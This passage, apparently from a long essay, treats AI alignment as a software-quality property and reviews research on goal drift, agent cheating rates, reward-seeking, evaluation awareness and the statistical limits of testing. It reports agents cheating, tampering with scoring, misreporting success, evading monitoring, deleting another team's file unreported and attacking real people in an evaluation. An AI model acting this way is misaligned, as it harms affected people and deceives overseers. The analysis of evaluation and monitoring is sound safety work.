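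To get an answer, an evaluator has to add assumptions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use one about randomness: the agent sometimes picks worse options, but less often the worse they are. For a single choice between A and B with no later consequences, this gives

reward(A) − reward(B) = λ × ln(P(A)/P(B))

The parameter λ is a measure of how random the agent's choices are. If λ is 1 and the agent picks A over B 90% of the time, A is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than B. In longer tasks, many reward functions still fit the agent's behavior, but an evaluator can recover the reward up to an additive constant by observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments. If λ is unknown, the unit is arbitrary too, so the result is at best an interval scale.

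Engineers often make a stronger assumption without stating it, which is that the agent's goal is on a short list of candidates. Suppose the CoinRun agent must be either a coin-seeker, which gets the coin in 95% of the separating levels, or an end-seeker, which gets it by accident in 20%. If the agent gets the coin in two of ten such levels, that result is about 190 million times as likely from an end-seeker as from a coin-seeker. This looks like overwhelming evidence for an end-seeker only because the list has two entries. A wall-seeker that gets the coin by accident just as often would fit the result equally well.

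### The part of the goal that nobody wrote down

These tests assume that the evaluator knows the right goal. For ordinary software, ISO/IEC defines product quality as meeting "stated and implied" needs, but the denominator B in its formulas generally comes from requirements or standards. The draft measurement standard acknowledges that specifying these needs completely at the start of development is very difficult, so it advises engineers to measure repeatedly as requirements change.

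Suppose the programming agent's instructions contain three requirements: repair the date function, pass the tests and finish by Friday. The agent meets all three but makes the program ten times slower. Its score is 1 − 0/3 = 1. If the evaluator adds five unwritten needs, including reasonable speed, the score becomes 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88. But there is no set number of unwritten needs, so another evaluator might list 50, and the same work would score 1 − 1/53, or about 0.98.

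Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, call this kind of failure "specification overfitting", where the software closely satisfies the written specification but doesn't solve the wider problem. They argue that better AI makes good specifications more important, because an AI system may simply implement a flawed requirement that an experienced developer might question. However, they may underestimate how much a model can infer. In an experiment on regulatory requirements that they cite, GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it saw whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. Context can evidently supply part of what a specification leaves out, but an evaluator still has to decide whether the model inferred the right thing.

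### Behaviour specifications as a reference

Some AI developers publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents are a promising reference because they state a target and exist in dated versions, so an evaluator can test each statement separately. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models this way on more than 100 statements, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

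A model can comply fully with a specification only if the specification is consistent. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. The 12 models they tested diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers traced many of these divergences to contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. For example, a principle to assume that users mean well can conflict with a rule meant to prevent harm. The language models that judged compliance with OpenAI's specification agreed with each other only moderately.

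A contradiction in the document limits the score a model can get. If 80 of 1,000 test cases fall under two statements that no answer can satisfy together, even a perfectly faithful model scores at most 0.92, and the missing 0.08 is due to the document. Vague statements can inflate the score, because a lenient judge can count almost any answer as "good judgement". Anthropic deliberately relies on judgement because rules can't anticipate every case, but this makes its constitution harder to use as a checklist.

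Evaluators can therefore use the clear and consistent parts of a published specification as the reference. They should state which version they used, report contradictory cases separately and leave the vague parts to human judges. Even then, the score measures fidelity to the developer's goals, and no developer's document contains the goal of the company that deploys the programming agent.

### Losing the goal over a long task

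An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock market and then pressured them to pursue competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

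*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, which were largely robust to the same pressure. However, many of them drifted when they continued from the action record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Companies that let several agents share a long task should therefore test the handovers as well.

An agent that drifts may not have acquired a new goal. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the task. An agent that buys the wrong shares because it bought them 50 times before may simply have become less goal-directed.

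A single average is a poor measure of drift. If an agent acts on its goal in all of its first 800 steps and in half of the next 200, its average is 0.9, but a buyer who plans to run it for 5,000 steps needs to know about the decline. Task length matters even when the risk is small and constant, since an agent with a 1% chance per hour of permanently switching goals has only a 37% chance of still pursuing the original one after 100 hours. Evaluators should therefore report fidelity for a given task length, much as they report reliability for a given period of operation.

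### What cheating rates show

Most current evidence on goal fidelity comes from tests of cheating. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8%, the highest, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

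Differences this large are informative, because an agent that cheats in most runs can't be trusted to do what its users intend on tasks like these. Small differences mean less, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Like the fraud detector's low error rate, the average can hide a pattern. A 4% rate could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario, perhaps because it has a specific rival goal or has misunderstood that task.

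An agent can cheat without having a wrong goal. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent achieved the written goal but ignored an unwritten one. Tampering with the program that calculates the score is much stronger evidence of a rival goal, so an evaluator of goal fidelity should count these two kinds of cheating separately.

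Instructions make a large difference too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating may have occurred because the models misunderstood whether they could search the web for solutions, but the remaining 8.5% is harder to explain this way. Four models cheated more under the stricter instructions.

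Cheating also has to be detected before anyone can count it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures on cheating as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into its tasks so that a program can reliably tell when an agent uses one. This makes the count more accurate for those loopholes, but it leaves out cheating that uses any others.

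There is less evidence from real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list shows that these failures happen outside tests, but nobody can calculate their rate without knowing the number of uses.

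### Behaving well for the wrong reason

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is working out what a grader (whatever process scores the model's output) would reward and acting on it. A low cheating rate doesn't rule out reward-seeking, even with better detection.

| | Cheats | Doesn't cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The agent writes the expected test results into the program because it predicts a higher reward | It considers doing so, but predicts that a grader would notice |
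| Not reward-seeking | A boat in a racing game goes in circles collecting points because training reinforced this | The agent repairs the program without thinking about the reward |

A cheating rate of zero can't distinguish an agent that simply repairs the program from one that refrains from cheating because it expects a grader to notice. Only the first has the goal its users intended. The second would cheat once it predicted that nobody was checking.

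Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
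3. They gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They subtracted one rate of broken promises from the other.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during training and had no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points, so the model became much more sensitive to the grader during training.

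This measures goal fidelity better than a cheating rate because it shows what the behaviour depends on. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the leadership, and a negative gap means the reverse. The researchers also tested the method on models trained to satisfy the grader, the users or the leadership. In a test of programming style, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to satisfy.

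The method has limits. It compares only the authorities that the evaluator names, and Højmark and colleagues apply their conclusions only to the kinds of task they tested. The documents can also have side effects. Both versions made the earlier o3 model break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. An outside buyer usually can't run the test, because it requires retraining the model.

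Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers would be easier than changing its beliefs through training, but the model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Training is meant to avoid this problem, but it can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, because both kinds of model behave alike while a grader is present. This is one case of a general theorem about indistinguishable hypotheses, which the next section explains.

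## Product quality, quality in use, and whether test results carry over

A buyer who reads that an AI model scored 0.95 for honesty wants to know how honest it will be with the buyer's own customers. The score describes product quality, while quality in use covers what happens to those customers. Anyone adding alignment to a software quality model has to decide which of the two it belongs to, and test results are useful only if they carry over from the product to its use.

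### Two models of quality

Until 2023, ISO/IEC 25010 contained both models. ISO/IEC then kept the product model there and moved quality in use to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019. The new model has three characteristics, which arc42 describes roughly as follows:

- beneficialness: how much benefit comes from using the system
- freedom from risk: how far the system reduces potential risks to such things as money, health, human life, society and the environment
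- acceptability: how favourably people respond when they accept or install the system

The payroll program's score of 0.925 for functional correctness measures product quality. Quality in use concerns whether employees receive the right pay on time and whether the payroll office is willing to rely on the program. Even a program with no faults would have poor quality in use if confusing labels led clerks to keep entering overtime in the wrong column.

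ISO/IEC's *Quality-in-use model* (2023) requires engineers to specify the context of use first, and to specify it again if the product is to serve a different context. A good result in one payroll office therefore doesn't automatically apply to another. The 2023 revision also widened the range of people whose interests count. According to *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use*, engineers now need new methods for measuring beneficialness and acceptability. Anyone who classifies alignment under quality in use will therefore find fewer ready-made formulas than in the product model.

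### Societal and ethical risk mitigation

The quality model for AI adds "societal and ethical risk mitigation" to quality in use, a sub-characteristic that sounds close to alignment. ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, defines it as the degree to which a product or system mitigates potential societal or ethical risks. According to a note, this includes accountability, fairness, privacy, explainability, human control of technology, labour practices and respect for the rule of law.

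Human control of technology overlaps with corrigibility, and most of the list would interest researchers who understand alignment as social judiciousness. But the definition concerns how well something mitigates a risk, and that something need not be the AI system. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to draft letters, the drafts often mislead customers about fees, and a clerk corrects every one before it is sent. The bank has mitigated the risk, although the system is no more honest than before. If the bank dismisses the clerk, the risk returns even though the software hasn't changed.

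The list also mixes properties of software with properties of organisations. Labour practices and professional responsibility are properties of the bank, not its AI system. Scoring the whole list with one number would require weighing a gain in privacy against a loss of human control, and the definition contains no rule for doing so.

The ISO/IEC draft does, however, include transparency in both the product model and the quality-in-use model, which sets a precedent for placing a property at both levels.

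### Where alignment belongs

The case for quality in use starts from the definition:

1. Alignment is agreement between what a system pursues or does and a stated target.
2. The target comes from particular people in a particular setting.
3. The same system can therefore be aligned in one setting and misaligned in another.
4. A property that changes with the setting while the system stays the same belongs to quality in use.

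The case for product quality starts from the reason for measuring alignment at all:

1. People need to know whether a system is aligned before they deploy it, because some of the harm a misaligned system could do is irreversible.
2. Quality in use becomes observable only once people use the system.
3. Alignment must therefore be measurable on the system itself.

Neither argument is conclusive. Step 4 of the first is too strong because engineers can fix the conditions in a standard test, as they do for a car's fuel consumption, and still have a product measure. The second argument shows that a product measure would be valuable, but not that one exists. Its second step is also too strong, since ISO/IEC's draft measurement standard, *Measurement of product quality* (2026), allows engineers to evaluate quality in use in "real or simulated use". A company can observe some quality in use before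 release by asking volunteers to try the system.

An example shows what each placement gets right. Suppose two companies build products on the same language model. One is a homework tutor for children, instructed to guide pupils towards the answer without giving it away. The other is an assistant for accountants, instructed to give the answer at once. In both products, the model largely ignores the instructions and gives the answer directly 90% of the time. It also lies in 3% of conversations in each product.

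| | Homework tutor | Accounting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model gives the answer directly | 90% | 90% |
| Conversations in which it does what the company wants | 10% | 90% |
| Conversations with a lie | 3% | 3% |
| Lies that users notice | 10% | 90% |
| Unnoticed lies in 10,000 conversations | 270 | 30 |

The same behaviour scores 0.1 for following the tutor's instructions and 0.9 for following the assistant's. The average, 0.5, describes neither product. This supports the placement under quality in use, but the measure can also be kept on the product side. A tester can give the model both kinds of instruction and count how often it follows the one it received. A model that does so 95% of the time in both cases will suit both companies, and the tester can find this out before either product exists.

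Honesty is easier to treat as product quality, because the model lies at the same rate in both products. The consequences still differ by a factor of nine, since accountants check figures against their records and children tend to believe what the tutor tells them. Corrigibility depends on the setting as well as the model, because a teacher may be entitled to change the tutor's instructions and a pupil is not.

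It therefore makes sense to specify alignment at both levels. The product measures would describe how a system responds to any given target and to whoever is in authority. The quality-in-use measures would cover whether a particular company has chosen a good target and what happens to the people affected. If the tutoring company tells the model to praise every answer, a faithful model will comply and score well on the product measures, but the pupils will learn less.

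This division of labour also suggests how to get from one level to the other. Suppose the model wrongly agrees with a user's mistake in 0.2% of conversations in which the user asks neutrally, and in 5% of those in which the user insists on the mistake. Then

failure rate in use = sum over situations of (share of the situation in use × failure rate in that situation)

If accountants insist in 2% of conversations, the formula gives the accounting assistant a failure rate of 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.3%. If pupils insist in 30%, the tutor's rate is 0.70 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 5%, or about 1.6%. Both companies can therefore use the same set of tests, provided that each knows how often its users insist. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate in each situation is the same in real use as in the tests.

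### A prerequisite is not a prediction

The draft measurement standard supports only part of that assumption. ISO/IEC recommends choosing inherent measures, such as those taken from source code, that are related strongly enough to behaviour to predict it. It treats good behaviour only as a prerequisite for quality in use, and makes no similar recommendation for predicting quality in use from behaviour.

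If good behaviour is necessary for quality in use, a system that behaves badly will disappoint its users. Buyers, however, usually want to infer good results in use from a passed test. That inference is reasonable for a payroll program, which calculates overtime the same way whether or not the payslips are real. It is less reliable for an AI model, which may respond to differences between a test and real use that have nothing to do with the task.

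Even when an AI model fails a test, testers can be wrong to infer that it will fail in use if they have observed the behaviour only under test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in production. In the evaluations, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in production, so a buyer who relied on the test results would have underestimated them all.

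The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them a correct or an incorrect objective shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. A model's guess about the purpose of a test can therefore make its score too low as well as too high.

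### The identifiability theorem

The more worrying error is a score that is too high. Earlier sections described systems that conceal an objective and goals that fit the same behaviour equally well. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts such cases into one general result, which needs four definitions:

1. **Evaluation regime.** An evaluator presents inputs according to some protocol, such as a benchmark, and records the responses. A sequence of inputs and responses is a history. However large the protocol, it covers only a finite set of histories, and a system can meet others after release.
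2. **Hypothesis.** A hypothesis about a system states how it would respond in every possible history, tested or not. "The tutor never lies" is one hypothesis, and "the tutor lies only when a parent is about to cancel the subscription" is another.
3. **Signal.** A system may receive information that correlates with being under test, such as the formatting of a prompt. It is evaluation-aware if its responses depend on such a signal. This doesn't require it to recognise the test in any human sense.
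4. **Equivalence.** Together with the protocol, each hypothesis gives a probability to every set of data that the test might produce. Two hypotheses are equivalent under the regime if they give all possible data sets the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only finitely many histories, that behaviour depends on the signal under some of the possible hypotheses, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything in the regime but disagree somewhere outside it. If all three hold, no test within the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart.

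In the proof, the probability of a single test history is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the evaluator presents that input and the probability that the system gives that response, averaged over the signals that occur during testing. The evaluator's inputs and the signals don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and by assumption the responses have the same probabilities under both. Every history, and therefore every data set of histories, is equally probable under both hypotheses. A rule that uses the data to choose between them can do no better than chance, however much data it has.

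So a passed test can't distinguish between systems that would have produced the same kind of data, such as an aligned system and one that behaves well only when it is being tested.

A passed test can still be very informative. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is aligned, an 8% chance that it is openly misaligned, and a 2% chance that it is misaligned but behaves well under test. The tests are thorough enough to catch every openly misaligned model, and this one passes. The probability that it is aligned rises to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.02), or about 98%, and the probability that it is misaligned falls from 10% to about 2.2%. To reduce that further, the buyer needs a different kind of evidence, because more tests of the same kind would leave it unchanged.

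A critic could object that the argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The assumption is also true of ordinary software. A payroll program that fails only on 29 February 2048 will match a perfect program in every test that leaves out that date. However, an engineer can deal with ordinary faults by sampling inputs from real use, because the sample will contain failures about as often as real use does. This remedy can fail for an evaluation-aware system, which may answer the same question well in the test and badly in use because the signal has changed.

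Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently depending on whether it was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. This proves that such systems can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Santos-Grueiro limits the claim. The impossibility result is conditional, since testing could in principle identify systems that were too simple to adapt to context. Good behaviour is not evidence of deception, and behavioural tests are still essential for filtering out incompetent systems. Benchmarks are valid estimates of performance under the conditions they cover, but they should not be used to claim how a system behaves everywhere. The theorem also treats alignment as a hidden property that governs all of a system's behaviour, so it does not apply to a buyer who cares only about an agreed list of tasks and can test them under the conditions of real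 use.

### How often models suspect a test

Current models can often detect, to some degree, that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the internal states linked being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

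In one test before the model's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of cases Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). This is even higher than Anthropic's figure, but Anthropic counted only cases where this appeared to affect a choice, and a model can consider the possibility without changing what it does. Neither percentage measures whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

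To judge whether test results carry over, a buyer would also need to know how often the model suspects it is being tested in real use. Suppose its behaviour depends only on whether it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of tests and 90% of real conversations, its failure rates in the two settings can differ by at most 6 percentage points. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, they can differ by as much as 91 points.

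Santos-Grueiro derives a more general bound:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of response. I is the information, in nats, that everything the system observes carries about which setting it is in, assuming both settings are equally common. If the system's only clue lets it guess the setting correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most about 0.2. A system that fails 1% of the time in tests could then fail up to about 21% of the time in use.

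Making the tests more realistic reduces I. If the clue is right only 51% of the time, the possible gap shrinks to about 2 percentage points. That is small enough for a buyer who worries about failures in one conversation in five, but it is 20 times a failure rate of 0.1%. To support claims about rare failures this way, developers would have to make their tests almost perfectly indistinguishable from real use.

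Testers can also estimate the effect of a particular clue directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Some prompts began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

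The result for Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with the finding that merely mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. One possible explanation is that this line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The difference between the two cheating rates, 27 percentage points for Fable 5.2, could serve as a quality measure, with 0 as the ideal. It would cover only the clues that testers thought to vary. A model that cheated equally often in both conditions would get a perfect score, so a buyer would also need to see the rates themselves.

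Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

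Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in an evaluation as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The model might also mistake a real situation for a test and behave badly there. Its suspicion does weaken the evidence from a passed test, because it might behave worse in a situation it took to be real.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

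Testing has a statistical limit even for a system that behaves identically in tests and in use. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need the probability of passing all n tests at a failure rate of p to be at most 5%. That requires n to be at least (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

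At ten million uses a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% would cause almost 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests with no failures. If one of the original 3,000 tests fails, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Aircraft engineers met this problem long ago. Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish that such software meets its required failure rates. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one system about 340,000 years, or a thousand systems running in parallel about 340 years.

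Butler and Finelli also examined whether redundancy avoids the problem. A company might have a second AI model check the tutor's answers. If the tutor makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of conversations and the checker misses 0.1% of such mistakes, only one conversation in a million should contain a serious mistake that goes uncaught. But this multiplication is valid only if the two models fail independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify that assumption at very low failure rates. Two models that learned from similar data may well fail on the same questions.

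Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that an observer who starts with no strong opinion about a system, and then sees it run for a period without failing, should give it roughly even odds of surviving another period of the same length. The model with 3,000 clean tests therefore has roughly even odds of getting through its next 3,000 uses without a failure, and at ten million uses a day, those take about 26 seconds.

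AI developers do have one advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that they can run huge numbers of conversations at once. For a chatbot, 30 million tests may be expensive but are not out of the question. Other difficulties then become more important:

- **Independence.** If testers create 3,000 prompts by making 100 small variations on each of 30 originals, and the model treats all variations alike, they have in effect run 30 tests. The upper limit is then about 10%, not 0.1%.
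- **Detection.** Nobody can read 30 million conversations, so an automatic judge has to find the failures. If the judge overlooks half of them, testers need twice as many clean results. If it also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 conversations, people have to check 30,000 false alarms.
- **Change.** The limit applies to the version that testers examined. After retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, a company can't simply assume that the old count still applies.

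The required limit depends on the kind of failure. A tutoring company might tolerate 10,000 clumsy explanations a day, as long as pupils can ask again. A failure that nobody can undo may be unacceptable even if it happens only once in ten million uses.

### Monitoring, limited claims and inspection

If tests can't establish enough before release, a company can keep measuring afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing (actively searching for bad behaviour). Monitoring real use measures quality in use directly, so nobody has to assume that test results carry over. It also produces far more data. At ten million uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will occur about ten times a day.

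Gradual release makes this safer. Suppose the tutoring company first opens its product to 1% of its eventual users, and they hold 100,000 conversations a day. If the company finds no failures in 30 days, or three million conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in a million. That limit applies to the full release only if the early users resemble the later ones and the company recognises failures when they happen.

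Monitoring suits failures that people can notice and repair, such as a wrong explanation that a teacher corrects the next day. It protects much less against a system that waits for an opportunity that comes only after wide release, because such a system would have a clean record throughout the trial. The identifiability theorem applies to monitored and unmonitored use just as it does to tests and real use. A company can avoid this problem by monitoring all use, though users may object on privacy grounds.

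Another reply is to make a narrower claim than that the tutor is honest. A certifier could state that version 4, with its current instructions, told no detected lies in 3,000 independent conversations sampled from pupils' questions in May. The rate of detectable lies under those conditions is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Santos-Grueiro recommends reading behavioural tests this way, and it fits the ISO/IEC 25019 requirement to specify the context of use.

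A statement about May is of limited use to a school that wants the tutor for next year. The company can make it more useful by restricting the product instead of extending the tests. If the tutor accepts only questions from a book of 5,000 exercises and replies with prepared hints, testers can check nearly everything it will ever do. But the tutor then loses the flexibility that people buy a language model for. To justify a broader claim, a company would have to combine several kinds of evidence in an explicit argument called an assurance case, which the next section discusses.

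The last option is to look inside the model. The theorem assumes that evaluators see only inputs and responses, and Santos-Grueiro proposes also recording the model's internal states. If a system that behaves well only under test has different internal states from an aligned one, evaluators might be able to tell them apart even when their responses are identical. This would be a product measure, available before release. It resembles the inherent measures that engineers take from source code, and Anthropic's figure of 43% already relies on readings of internal states.

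Such a measure is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside tests. Checking this is hard for the same reason that checking a lie detector is hard, because models that researchers have built to misbehave may differ internally from a model that developed the misbehaviour on its own.

The theorem also applies to inspection if inspection only adds more data from the same tests. Two models could have the same internal states in every test and still differ in situations that nobody tested. To escape this limit, engineers would have to understand the mechanism well enough to work out what it would do in those situations, as a programmer can with the payroll program by reading the line of code that handles 29 February. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods of inspecting language models are good enough to give such guarantees.

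## Whether the parts add up to alignment

Even if honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity each had a sound measure, a buyer would still need to know whether the three cover everything that matters, and how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Researchers have proposed many lists of the parts of alignment, but none of them settles either question.

### Existing lists of parts

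The best-known list comes from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant tries to do what is in people's best interests, an honest one tries to give them accurate information and not deceive them, and a harmless one tries not to harm them. The paper also considers a fourth "H", "handleable", which is close to corrigibility.

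The survey *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao et al., 2023) sorts alignment concerns into 29 sub-categories under seven headings: safety, reliability, robustness, fairness, social norms, resistance to misuse, and reasoning and explainability. Another survey, *AI Alignment* (Jiaming Ji et al., 2023), lists four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

Nothing has clearly replaced these lists, but researchers have revised them in several directions:

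- Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles*, keep the three words but want developers to set priorities among them for each context.
- *Pressure Reveals Character* extends them to 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility and scheming. Helpfulness no longer has its own category.
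- OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* uses fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) takes its dimensions from 13 earlier works, and each dimension appears in at least three of them.
- Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, assess the whole deployed system on capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency.

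### Gaps and overlaps

| List | Honesty | Corrigibility | Goal fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Named | Considered as a fourth "H" | Partly, under helpfulness |
| Liu and colleagues | No heading of its own | No heading of its own | No heading of its own |
| Ji and colleagues | Under interpretability | Under controllability | Under robustness |
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | Named | Named | Spread over corrigibility and scheming |
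| Raza and colleagues | No dimension of its own | Partly, under oversight | One of the measures for agents |

A list of parts can avoid gaps if the parts are very broad. Askell and colleagues argue that an assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people is likely to be highly aligned with their interests. This is plausible mainly because "helpful" already covers almost everything those people could want. But measuring whether an assistant acts in people's best interests is just as hard as measuring alignment.

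Honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity together don't cover all of alignment. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find its most anxious customers and sell them insurance they don't need. The agent tells no lies, stops whenever an authorised person asks, and pursues exactly the goal it was given, so it would score 1 on all three parts.

Adding harmlessness closes this gap but creates an overlap. Askell and colleagues point out that helpfulness and harmlessness are the same thing if failing to help someone counts as harming them, and that honesty follows from both because people value it. They list honesty separately because it deserves special attention. That is a good reason to put it on a checklist, but overlapping criteria distort a total score by counting the same fault twice. A car assistant that lies about faulty brakes, for example, loses marks for both honesty and harmlessness.

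### Do the scores move together?

Overlaps and weights would matter little if all the scores rose and fell together, because the best system on one part would usually be the best on the others. *Pressure Reveals Character* found something like this, with one dimension accounting for 60% of the variation. But a single AI judge scored all 37 behaviours on the same scale, which can itself make scores agree.

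Studies that combine tests from different sources found much less agreement. Among OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the average correlation was 0.107, and the strongest dimension accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in randomly shuffled data. Wang and colleagues concluded that their results for AI agents didn't justify inferring a common safety factor.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models for this part of the study. A single dimension fitted the data badly, and the analysis needed three, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a developer who improved a model's score on one of these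 behaviours might well lower its score on the other.

A useful total should also predict misbehaviour that nobody has tested for. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models' scores on seven safety benchmarks with the misalignment that emerged during reinforcement learning. Most of the benchmarks failed to predict it. The best predictor was a sycophancy benchmark, on which a higher score means less sycophancy. Its correlation with misalignment was −0.87 in one training environment and −0.57 in another, but in a third it was +0.31 and not statistically significant.

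### Turning three scores into one

Suppose system P scores 0.95 for honesty, 0.40 for corrigibility and 0.95 for goal fidelity, and system Q scores 0.75 on each. Which is better depends on how the buyer combines the scores.

| Rule | P | Q | What makes up for a loss on one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.77 | 0.75 | An equal gain on any other part |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.71 | 0.75 | A proportional gain, so doubling one score offsets halving another |
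| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.75 | Nothing, if the loss is on the weakest part |

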